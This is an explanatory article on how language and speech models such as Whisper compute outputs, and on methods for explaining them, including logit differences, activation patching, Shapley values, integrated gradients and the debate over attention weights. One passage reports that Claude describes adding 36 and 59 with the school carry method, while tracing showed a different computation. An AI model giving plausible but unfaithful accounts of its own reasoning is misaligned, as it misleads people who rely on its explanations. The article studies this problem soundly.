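# Explaining the outputs of language and speech models: methods, checks and limits

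## How text and speech models produce an output

Interpretability, also called explainability, is the study of why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it gives. A text or speech model's output might be a label on an email, a transcript of a phone call or a chatbot's answer. Engineers set up a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters). A training procedure then adjusts those numbers until the formula predicts its training data well, so nobody writes the rules that lead to an output. Anyone who has the trained model can print out every number that goes into an answer, but the printout doesn't show what the numbers stand for. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, wrote that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

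An explanation has to point at some part of the calculation, so it helps to know the parts.

### A written sentence

Given the unfinished sentence "She served the fish with white", a language model scores every possible next piece of text, including "rice", which most people would guess. Nearly all current language models do this with a design called the decoder-only transformer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as examples, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

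The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each word is probably one token, so there are six. The model has a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. It looks up each token's row and combines it with information about the token's position. The resulting list of numbers is the token's embedding.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. The bookkeeping is plain addition, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out in full and which in words comes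 to

> stream after layer ℓ = embedding + everything that the components of layers 1 to ℓ have added

In small models the vector has a few hundred entries, in large ones tens of thousands. The addition matters a great deal for explanation, because a sum comes apart into its terms, and one can ask how much each term contributed to the word "rice". (It does not come apart perfectly. Each layer rescales the stream before reading it, and the tidy formula folds that step away.)

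Each layer has two halves. The first is attention, the only step that moves information from one position to another. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head does two jobs that are easy to run together. One job is to settle which positions to read. The head computes a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from each available position, multiplies them, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. The other job is to settle what to copy from those positions, and for that the head uses a separate matrix. With xⱼ for the stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives to position j, and V and O for two matrices that training has fixed, the head adds this to position i:

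> O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V · xⱼ

At "white", a head might put most of its weight on "fish" and copy across something like "food". The weights A show that the head read "fish", but not whether it copied the word's meaning, its grammatical number or the fact that it is short. This is one reason a map of attention weights is a doubtful explanation. In a decoder-only model, a head can read only the current and earlier positions.

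The second half of the layer is a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, made of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream at one position, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to the result. It has no access to other positions. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, so the stream has too few entries to give each neuron its own. Models appear to fit many properties into this limited space by storing them in overlapping form, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues said in 2021 that they had made much less progress in understanding neurons than attention heads.

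After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position, "white", by an unembedding matrix, which yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities. As *Failure by Interference* (2025) sets out, the software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the whole calculation again for the next one, so a chatbot's paragraph is a few hundred separate outputs. When the software draws at random, chance is part of the reason a particular word appears.

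The computation between the first and last layers is the hard part to explain. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and the next-token prediction can be read from it at the last. Elhage and colleagues worked out that a transformer with no layers, which goes straight from embedding to unembedding, could learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For our sentence, such a model would predict whatever usually follows "white", perhaps "house", so any influence the fish has on the prediction must come from the layers.

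### The same sentence, spoken

Suppose somebody takes two and a half seconds to say "She served the fish with white rice". At the usual 16,000 measurements of air pressure per second, the recording is a list of 40,000 numbers, none of which means anything alone. Many speech models therefore start from a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the sound has in each pitch band at each moment. The recogniser Whisper, described in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses a spectrogram with 80 bands, computed over a 25-millisecond window that moves along the recording in 10-millisecond steps. Each step gives one frame, a short slice of the recording, so the sentence has about 250 frames.

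Speech models come in three main designs, and they differ in where the words come from.

**Self-supervised encoders** learn from recordings without transcripts. In *wav2vec 2.0*, Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) apply a stack of sliding filters to the raw signal, rather than to a spectrogram, to produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds. A transformer then processes all the vectors together, using later ones as well as earlier ones. During training, about half of the time steps are hidden, in stretches of about 300 milliseconds, and the transformer must identify the sound unit that belongs in each gap among 100 wrong ones from the same recording. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) instead train the model to predict labels. They sorted frames into 100 clusters by acoustic shape, trained a model to predict the cluster number of each hidden frame, then sorted that model's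 internal vectors into 500 clusters and trained again. The clusters are crude, but Hsu, Bolte and colleagues say that consistent labels matter more than correct ones.

Neither model can produce a transcript yet. Engineers add a new output layer that scores letters at every frame and train it on transcribed speech. A rule then merges repeats and drops blanks, which reduces a long run of frame-by-frame guesses to a word such as "rice". Baevski and colleagues trained their large model on 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts and then on only ten minutes with them, and it got 4.8% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings. A separate text language model helped to choose among candidate transcripts, so any explanation of a word from such a system has to consider that model too.

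**Encoder-decoder recognisers** train the part that processes audio and the part that writes text together. Most interpretability research on speech uses one of these, Whisper. Its encoder turns the spectrogram into 50 vectors per second. It always works on 30 seconds, padding shorter clips, so it produces 1,500 vectors, of which our sentence fills about 125. The decoder writes the transcript token by token. It is a language model much like the one above, but each layer has an extra step called cross-attention, in which the query comes from the text written so far, and the keys and the copied content come from the encoder's vectors. Before writing "rice", the decoder can therefore attend to both the earlier word "white" and a stretch of sound. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Special tokens at the start specify the spoken language and whether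 to transcribe or translate.

Whisper-large-v3, the version that comes up most often, has 32 encoder layers, 32 decoder layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Its spectrogram has 128 bands instead of 80. OpenAI trained it on 1 million hours of audio with loosely matched transcripts and 4 million hours transcribed by an earlier Whisper model, according to the *Whisper* model card.

In the 2023 blog post *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid took the smallest Whisper model, which has 39 million parameters, and a clip that begins "hot ones. The show where celebrities answer hot questions". Reid replaced the first 50 encoder vectors, which cover one second of sound, with the vectors for empty audio. The transcript lost "hot ones" and otherwise stayed the same. When Reid supplied only empty audio and a first word, the decoder tended to continue with words that commonly follow it. Reid tested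 only a handful of clips on this small model, but the results fit Whisper's design. The decoder takes each word from a narrow stretch of sound, and when the sound contains no speech to transcribe, it predicts what usually comes next in text. OpenAI suspects that this mixture of transcribing and predicting is why Whisper sometimes writes words nobody spoke.

**Audio-language models** join a speech encoder to a text language model, so that a user can ask questions about a recording as well as transcribe it. A projector, or adapter, connects the two. It is needed because developers usually train the two halves separately and their internal numbers rarely match, as *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) points out. In one popular recipe, developers train only the projector. The projector also shortens the sequence. Mistral's *Voxtral* (2025) reduces a Whisper encoder's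 50 vectors per second to 12.5, after tests in which 6.25 lowered French transcription accuracy by more than a percentage point. The text model receives these vectors where token embeddings would go, then processes them as it did the written sentence. In the larger Voxtral, the encoder has 640 million parameters and the language decoder has 22.9 billion, or 94% of the total.

Because so much of the system is trained on text, it may favour likely wording over what was said. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) used 700 synthesised sentences in which the speaker says something unlikely that sounds like something likely, such as "white lice" where a listener expects "white rice". Whisper-large-v3 output the likely wording in 153 of them, and Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model with 8.2 billion parameters, did so in 251. The paper describes both systems as using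 the same encoder, so the extra errors must arise after it, though the encoder may have contributed to the others.

Some newer models use one vocabulary for text and sound. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 2,048 audio tokens alongside the ordinary text tokens, so a single output layer scores both.

The sentence changes length many times on its way through these systems:

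| Form of the sentence | Units per second | Units in 2.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recording | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Whisper's spectrogram | 100 | 250 |
| Vectors in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or Whisper's encoder | about 50 | about 125 |
| Voxtral, after the adapter | 12.5 | about 31 |
| Written text | – | about 7 tokens |

### What makes speech harder to explain

The simplest way to test whether "fish" mattered in the written sentence is to remove it and run the model again. Sound, however, is a continuous signal with no smallest piece to remove, and whatever an experimenter puts in the gap (silence, noise, a splice) is also a sound that the model responds to.

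A single word also spreads over many frames. If "rice" lasts 0.3 seconds, it covers 30 spectrogram frames and 15 encoder vectors, and nothing in the recording marks where it begins. Hsu and colleagues list these unknown boundaries among the main obstacles to training a speech model. They are just as much of a problem when explaining the model's output, because a method that scores each encoder vector separately scores only a fifteenth of "rice" at a time.

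The same 15 vectors carry the word, the speaker's pitch and accent, the mood and the room. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the speaker's effect using recordings in which different people speak the same lines. It compared how far a model's vector moves when a different speaker says the same words with how far it moves when the same speaker says different words. At the output of Whisper-Small's encoder, the first distance was 84% of the second, even though the model was trained on transcripts, which doesn't obviously require information about who is talking. So when an explanation highlights a stretch of audio, it doesn't show whether the model responded to what the person said or to how they sounded.

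A speech encoder has no vocabulary of its own, and its output vectors were never meant to become words directly. HuBERT's training does give it a set of labels, but they are cluster numbers with no predefined meaning. In a text model, by contrast, a researcher can multiply the residual stream at a middle layer by the unembedding matrix to get a ranked list of words, which is crude but often readable.

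### Faithful and plausible explanations

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that two qualities of an explanation should be kept separate. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, and plausible if people find it convincing.

When Claude explains how it added two numbers, it can describe a correct method that differs from the one Anthropic's researchers found by tracing its internal activity. Asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The tracing showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that worked out its last digit, which together gave 95. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do them some other way. By Anthropic's own account, the tracing captures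 only a fraction of the computation, but it did reveal a method that Claude's explanation leaves out.

A misleading explanation of how a model computes 36 + 59 would do little harm. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

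They also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs, and a determined critic can always find one. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls measuring this an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one model or task to the next.

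## Turning "why did it say that?" into a question a method can answer

"Why did it write 'rice'?" is too vague to test. Before running any method, an investigator has to settle which output to explain, what other output to compare it with, how to score the difference, what the explanation should be made of, what access they have to the model, and who will read the result.

The output can be a label, a token, a word or a whole answer. Labels and single tokens are easy because the model computes a score for each one. A word may consist of several tokens, and multiplying their probabilities overstates the word's probability if the same tokens could also begin a longer word, as Italian "professore" begins "professoressa". *The Unheard Alternative* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025), a study of speech translation, corrects for this by including the probability that the word ends there. A whole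 answer is harder because its probability depends on its wording as well as its content. It usually helps to reduce the answer to one yes-or-no property, such as whether it names the right city.

### Rather than what?

When Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he answered "because that's where the money is". As Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) point out in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, that explains why he robbed banks rather than other places. The questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone. A contrastive explanation makes the comparison explicit by explaining why a model produced one output (the target) instead of another (the foil).

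People rarely state the foil, so listeners have to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 people short stories, such as one about a woman opening a window. One group chose what a person asking "why?" had in mind, and another chose what could have happened instead. The two groups' choices correlated at 0.82. Language models guessed less reliably. GPT-5.2 picked the most common human reading in 10 of 15 stories, and the older Llama-3.1-70B did so in 12. It therefore helps to state the foil when asking a chatbot to explain itself.

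The foil matters even more when the model chooses from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". A standard attribution put most of the weight on "from", which is reasonable because "from" rules out nearly everything that doesn't end in "-ing". But when they asked why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", the important word was "dog", and for "barking" rather than "walking" it was "stop". All three answers can be true of the same model. They also tested sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word should matter. Contrastive scores generally identified that word better than standard scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers.

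### The logit difference

Suppose a recogniser hears our sentence about the fish and gives "rice" a logit of 5.0 and "lice" a logit of 3.0. Softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e raised to its logit, so

> P(rice) / P(lice) = e^5.0 / e^3.0 = e^2.0 ≈ 7.4

The logit difference is 2.0, and the odds are about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "rice". The rest of the vocabulary cancels out.

Both words end in the same sound. If hearing "-ice" clearly adds 3.0 to both logits, they become 8.0 and 6.0, but the difference is still 2.0 and the odds are still 7.4 to 1. If all other tokens together have a weight of 100, on a scale where "rice" starts at e^5.0 ≈ 148, the probability of "rice" rises from 55% to 86%. Someone scoring by probability would therefore report that "-ice" is a major reason for the output. That is a correct answer to why the model wrote "rice" rather than any other word,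 but a wrong answer to why it didn't write "lice".

The logit difference also suits the way a transformer works because, unlike a probability, it splits into one contribution per component, as the residual stream does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Near certainty, even a large increase in the logit barely changes the probability. In an example from *Forbidden Facts* (2023), moving a token from 99% to 99.9999% takes a logit increase of 9.22.

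The logit difference can grow because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so an intervention that only damages the model may look helpful if it lowers a strong wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but they advise checking the two logits separately and computing several other scores. The logit difference also ignores all other candidates, so "rice" can beat "lice" by 2.0 while the model writes "fries".

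### When the score answers a different question

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, using prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They restored internal activations at different words and measured how far the right answer recovered. The last token of the subject's name mattered 4.33 times as much as the middle tokens when they measured recovery by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when they used logit difference. With the same model and prompts, recall seemed to happen at one particular token under the first metric but hardly did under the second.

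Measuring probability can also hide components that work against an answer, because probability can't go below zero. In another of their experiments, the altered prompt had already lowered the right answer's probability to about 3%, leaving little room for any component to lower it further. They found both attention heads that suppress the right answer when they measured the logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

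Putting a foil in the formula doesn't guarantee a contrastive answer either. Conti and colleagues studied how a model translates an English speaker's "I am curious" into languages that mark gender, such as Italian, where the choice is "curiosa" or "curioso". They masked patches of the spectrogram and measured how the probabilities changed. The usual formula subtracts the drop in the foil's probability from the drop in the target's. Suppose masking one patch halves both probabilities, the target's from 0.80 to 0.40 and the foil's from 0.002 to 0.001. The odds between the two forms stay at 400 to 1, so the patch didn't affect the choice of gender, yet the formula gives it a score of 0.399. Conti and colleagues instead use the target's share of the combined probability, p(target) / (p(target) + p(foil)), which doesn't change in this example, so the score is zero.

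On English-to-French translation, maps from the usual formula correlated at 0.93 with maps that used no foil, compared with 0.33 for maps from the share. When the researchers deleted the 5% of the spectrogram with the highest scores under the share, more than 70% of the feminine words switched to masculine, counting only cases where the model still produced one of the two forms. For masculine words, the figure levelled off at about 30%. The researchers suspect that masculine is the model's default, in which case it may not depend on any sound that could be deleted.

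In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured the combined effect of such choices. The study ran 15,840 combinations of published settings for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, all on one task, and converted each resulting circuit into a short statement of where in the network the behaviour happens and how many parts it involves. Slightly under half of the combinations produced a circuit. Among those, two combinations disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers. Fixing the score reduced disagreement to 59.4%, more than fixing any other single setting did. The exact figures may not carry over from this one small, old model, but it is hard to check an explanation without knowing which score it used.

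### Units, access and readers

An explanation can attribute an output to parts of the input, training examples or parts of the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares these three approaches. The input parts are usually words for text, while for speech they are frames or, more usefully, stretches long enough to contain a word.

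The right unit of explanation depends on the reader. A patient whose medical dictation contains an invented sentence can use the explanation "the system wrote this during a four-second pause". An engineer trying to repair the recogniser may prefer to know which attention head was involved. Mahale drafts one statement for a person overseeing the system, which starts with the layers involved, and another for a person affected by a decision, which starts with the part of the input that mattered.

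Access limits the choice further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), white-box access to weights, activations and gradients, and grey-box access, which lies in between. A gradient shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each number. Information about how the developer built the system, such as its training records, is separate from all three. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), what an investigator can access after an incident depends largely on who they are. The developer has the weights and training data, a company that deploys somebody else's model has its logs and prompts, and an outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs unless the others cooperate.

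### Which method fits which question

Most questions about an output are of one of six types:

| Question | Method that fits | Access and cost | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which part of the input mattered? | Attribution, by removing parts or by gradients | Removal needs only outputs, but many runs. Gradients need the weights, but few runs | Changing this part, in this way, changes the score of this output |
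| Which training data mattered? | Influence functions, which estimate the effect of leaving an example out of training | Weights and training data. Very expensive at full scale | These examples probably pushed towards the output. Confirming it takes retraining |
| What does the model represent? | Probes, lenses, sparse autoencoders | Activations. A probe is cheap but needs labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is costly to train | The information is available at this layer, whether or not the model uses it |
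| What does the model use? | Activation patching, switching parts off, steering | The ability to change activations. At least one run per change | Changing this state changes the output on the inputs tested |
| By what steps? | Circuits and attribution graphs | Weights and activations. Heavy computing and a lot of expert time | These parts reproduce the behaviour on the inputs tested. Other sets of parts might too |
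| What does the model say about itself? | Ask it, then change the factor it names | Outputs only. Cheap | The model gives this reason, and changing that factor does or doesn't change the answer |

The last column follows the rule that evidence for a weaker kind of claim doesn't establish a stronger one, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) defend in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They separate three kinds of claim, from weakest to strongest: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that changing one would have changed the other in this particular case. If a probe can read a speaker's accent from a layer, the accent may still have had no effect on the transcript. If restoring one activation brings back the right answer, that activation is enough to produce it, but the model may also be able to produce it another way. Joshi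 and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supports. They blame unsettled terms such as "encodes" more than the findings themselves.

### A sentence from silence

A user might complain that Whisper wrote "thank you for watching" when nobody was speaking. The right output was an empty transcript, which requires Whisper to produce its end-of-transcript marker immediately. The natural contrast is therefore between the first invented word and that marker. Using another stock phrase as the foil, such as "see you next time", would explain why Whisper produced one phrase rather than the other, which isn't the complaint.

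Word error rate, the usual score for transcripts, doesn't work on audio without speech because it compares the output with the words somebody spoke. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts any text as an error. The result then depends on whether punctuation counts as text. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran Whisper-large-v3 on 42 clips of empty-room noise. It wrote words on 61.9% of them and wrote something, even if only a full stop, on all of them. A score based only on audio without speech also rewards a model for writing less, even if it misses real speech. One version of Whisper adapted for Malay wrote words on 16.7% of the clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of test phrases that were in the audio, against 69.8% for Whisper-large-v3.

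With the contrast and score settled, the complaint becomes several experiments:

- **Did the silence cause it?** *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) started with 80 recordings that Whisper transcribes correctly and added noise or silence before the speech, after it, or both. If invented words appear only in the altered recordings, the added sound is responsible.
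- **Does the encoder contain a warning sign?** Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that it does. A simple linear boundary on the encoder's activations can separate clips that trigger invented text from those that don't, especially in deeper layers.
- **Can changing the model's internal states stop it?** Aparin and colleagues steered the encoder and cut the rate in Whisper-large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33% on non-speech audio. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) switched off decoder attention heads one at a time. Eight of the 20 heads turned out to contribute to the problem, and switching off the worst lowered the rate by more than 30%.

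The last two results identify two places, one in the encoder and one in the decoder, where an intervention reduces the error. Neither experiment can show where the error begins, so the results don't conflict over which component is at fault.

### The wrong city

Suppose a chatbot names Chicago as the capital of Illinois. The capital is Springfield, and *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025) uses this pair as an example of a correct answer and an "intuitive" one. "Why Chicago rather than Philadelphia?" has an easy but useless answer, which is that the prompt mentioned Illinois. "Why Chicago rather than 'I don't know'?" is about whether the model detects that it lacks the answer. The user most likely means "why Chicago rather than Springfield?", and the score is then the logit difference between the two cities, or the ratio of their whole-word probabilities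 if the names span several tokens.

There are at least three rival explanations, and an outsider can begin to test each one without access to the model's internals.

The conversation may have misled the model. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) told models that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital. The models answered London or Warsaw at least 80% of the time. If an earlier message called Chicago the capital, the test is to delete that message and ask again.

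The chatbot may instead have chosen Chicago because the city is famous. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a tendency across 22 models to choose well-known wrong options over obscure right ones in multiple-choice questions. If fame is the cause, the chatbot should also tend to choose Philadelphia over Harrisburg as the capital of Pennsylvania, but answer correctly for Massachusetts, whose capital, Boston, is also its best-known city.

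The model may also have failed to retrieve the fact that rules Chicago out. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that wrong answers were more common when a model missed a separate question about the fact that excludes the tempting answer than when it missed one about whether the right answer fits. A useful check is to ask the chatbot, in a fresh conversation, whether Chicago is a state capital. If it correctly says no, the model has the knowledge, but the original question didn't bring it out.

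Finding out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer requires access to its activations and a second prompt to compare with the original. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a model that handle the landmark, while replacing it with an Italian translation locates the parts that handle the language. In our chatbot's prompt, replacing "Illinois" with "Pennsylvania" would mostly find the parts that track the state, because the capital and the largest city both change. Comparing "the capital of Illinois" with "the largest city in Illinois" keeps the state fixed and traces the distinction the chatbot got wrong.

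Someone with the training data could look for the source of a model's mistake, but may not find a sentence that states it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on Wikipedia and used influence functions to rank the sentences behind facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Of the ten top-ranked sentences per query, 66% on average mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. An error about one city can also depend on text about another. In the same study, removing the sentences about Warsaw could lead a model to answer correctly that Prague is the capital of the Czech Republic, apparently because Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

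Finally, the user could ask the chatbot why it rejected Springfield. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes how to check such a reason when the model chooses between written profiles. If the model says a rejected option's profile lacks some fact, the experimenter adds it and asks the model to choose again, then repeats the test with an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead. If both sentences shift the choice equally, the stated reason does not explain the choice.

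## Finding which words and which training examples mattered

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The scores depend on the method as well as the model.

Suppose a model rates how positive a text is. It gives 0 to an empty text, −1 to "not", +3 to "good" and −2 to "not good". How much did each word contribute to the −2?

### Removing words

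The simplest method is deletion, also called leave-one-out. It removes one word at a time and subtracts the new score from the original:

> "not": −2 − 3 = −5
>
> "good": −2 − (−1) = −1

Both words get negative scores because removing either one would raise the rating. But the two scores add up to −6, while the whole phrase moved the rating only from 0 to −2. Deletion counts the reversal of "good" by "not" twice, once for each word. Deletion can also miss words that matter. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", removing either one may barely change the rating, so both can score close to zero.

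Shapley values, which economists use to divide shared costs, avoid the double counting. The method adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each word adds. "Not good" has only two orders:

| Order | "not" adds | "good" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −1 | −1 |
| "good" first | −5 | +3 |
| Average | −3 | +1 |

These scores do add up to −2, but "good" now has a positive score. Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion measures the effect of removing "good" from this phrase, which is useful for finding out how the model would have rated the text without the word. The Shapley value averages the effect of "good" in this phrase with its effect on an empty text, which is useful for dividing the −2 among the words.

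Shapley values take much more computation as the input gets longer. The words of a seven-word sentence can be removed in 5,040 different orders, so SHAP, the usual family of methods for computing these values, relies on samples and shortcuts for longer inputs. Many of the shortened texts are also ungrammatical, and the model's output may change because of the broken grammar as well as the missing word.

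LIME, a method from 2016, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input. It removes random sets of words, records the score each time, and finds the weight per word that best predicts those scores. Versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. If all four versions of "not good" count equally, the best-fitting weights are −3 and +1, the same as the Shapley values. The formula is wrong by 1 on every version, because a sum of separate word weights cannot represent "not" reversing the effect of "good". If the fit ignores the empty text, the weights become −5 and −1, the same as deletion. Whether "good" gets a positive or negative weight can therefore depend on how steeply LIME discounts distant versions.

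### Using gradients

Deletion needs one run of the model per word. If you have access to the weights, a single backward pass gives the gradient for every word. "Gradient times input" multiplies each number in a word's embedding by its gradient and adds up the products. The sum estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant.

Gradient times input often fails to show how much an input mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if x were 0. This problem is called saturation.

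Their solution, integrated gradients, uses the gradients along the whole route from a reference input x′ to the actual input x:

> contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

An input's contribution is its distance from the reference input, multiplied by the average slope along the path between them. In the example, the reference input is 0, so the distance is 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the contribution is 1.

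The contributions always sum to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. During each tiny step along the route, the output changes by the sum, over all inputs, of slope times distance moved. An input's contribution is its part of that sum added up over all the steps, so the contributions together equal the total change. In practice, the software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps.

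The phrase "not good" shows how the gradient methods relate to the earlier ones. We can write its rating as −a + 3b − 4ab, where a and b go from 0 to 1 as "not" and "good" fade in. At the full phrase, the gradients are −5 for "not" and −1 for "good", which match the deletion results. Averaged along the route, the gradients are −3 and +1, which match the Shapley values.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different answers. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values split it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

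Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives corrected sets of properties that do identify it uniquely. These proofs are useful only to someone who wants those properties, and they don't determine which reference input to use. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of all zeros, but the points between it and a real word's embedding generally don't correspond to any word.

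### The dispute over attention weights

Models that use attention produce attention weights every time they run, and researchers used to present these weights as explanations without computing anything else. Two papers from 2019 started a long debate about this practice.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly tested LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text word by word, with one attention layer on top. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between attention weights and deletion was about 0.3. They then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. When they moved the attention from "waste" to "was" in one negative review, the prediction stayed effectively the same. Shuffling the weights at random changed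 that prediction by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network learns its attention together with everything else, so weights put in by hand are not a real alternative explanation. They ran four experiments of their own:

- **Equal weights.** They forced the network to attend equally to every word. On two news tasks, accuracy (measured by F1, which combines precision and recall) fell by less than 0.01. Attention hardly mattered there, so those tasks couldn't settle the argument.
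- **Retraining.** They trained eight models from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes in a medical dataset, the attention weights varied a lot between ordinary runs, which made the altered weights on that task less surprising.
- **Borrowed weights.** They gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753, compared with 0.404 for equal weights.
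- **A trained adversary.** They trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked, though less dramatically than changing the weights one text at a time. The adversary's weights were usually much worse in the simpler network, scoring 0.503 on the diabetes task.

Learned attention contains information about which words matter, but models can make the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that such differences should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients and deletion aren't the ground truth either.

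The networks in this dispute had one set of attention weights per text, but even a small language model such as Llama-3.2-1B has 512 attention heads, each with its own set. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that importance scores for words should come from methods designed to produce them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested and points out that most of the evidence came from classifiers.

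Attention can support an attribution if it is first calibrated against the effects of actually removing parts of the input. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) removed random parts of 2,000 example inputs, 32 times each, and learned how much weight to give each attention head when predicting the effects. On new text, their method does about as well as running many removals and takes less than half the time of one run of the model. Simply averaging the heads works for some models but fails badly for others.

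### What attribution scores cannot guarantee

In the saturation example, integrated gradients gave x a contribution of 1, even though raising or lowering x slightly from 2 doesn't change the output. The function f(x) = x/2 also gets a contribution of 1 at x = 2, but there any small change in x changes the output. Someone who sees only the score can't tell which function they have.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both requirements. The theorem also needs two conditions:

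- The input can vary continuously around the example, and the reference input (or some of them, if there are several) lies outside that neighbourhood.
- The type of model is flexible enough to represent functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks are.

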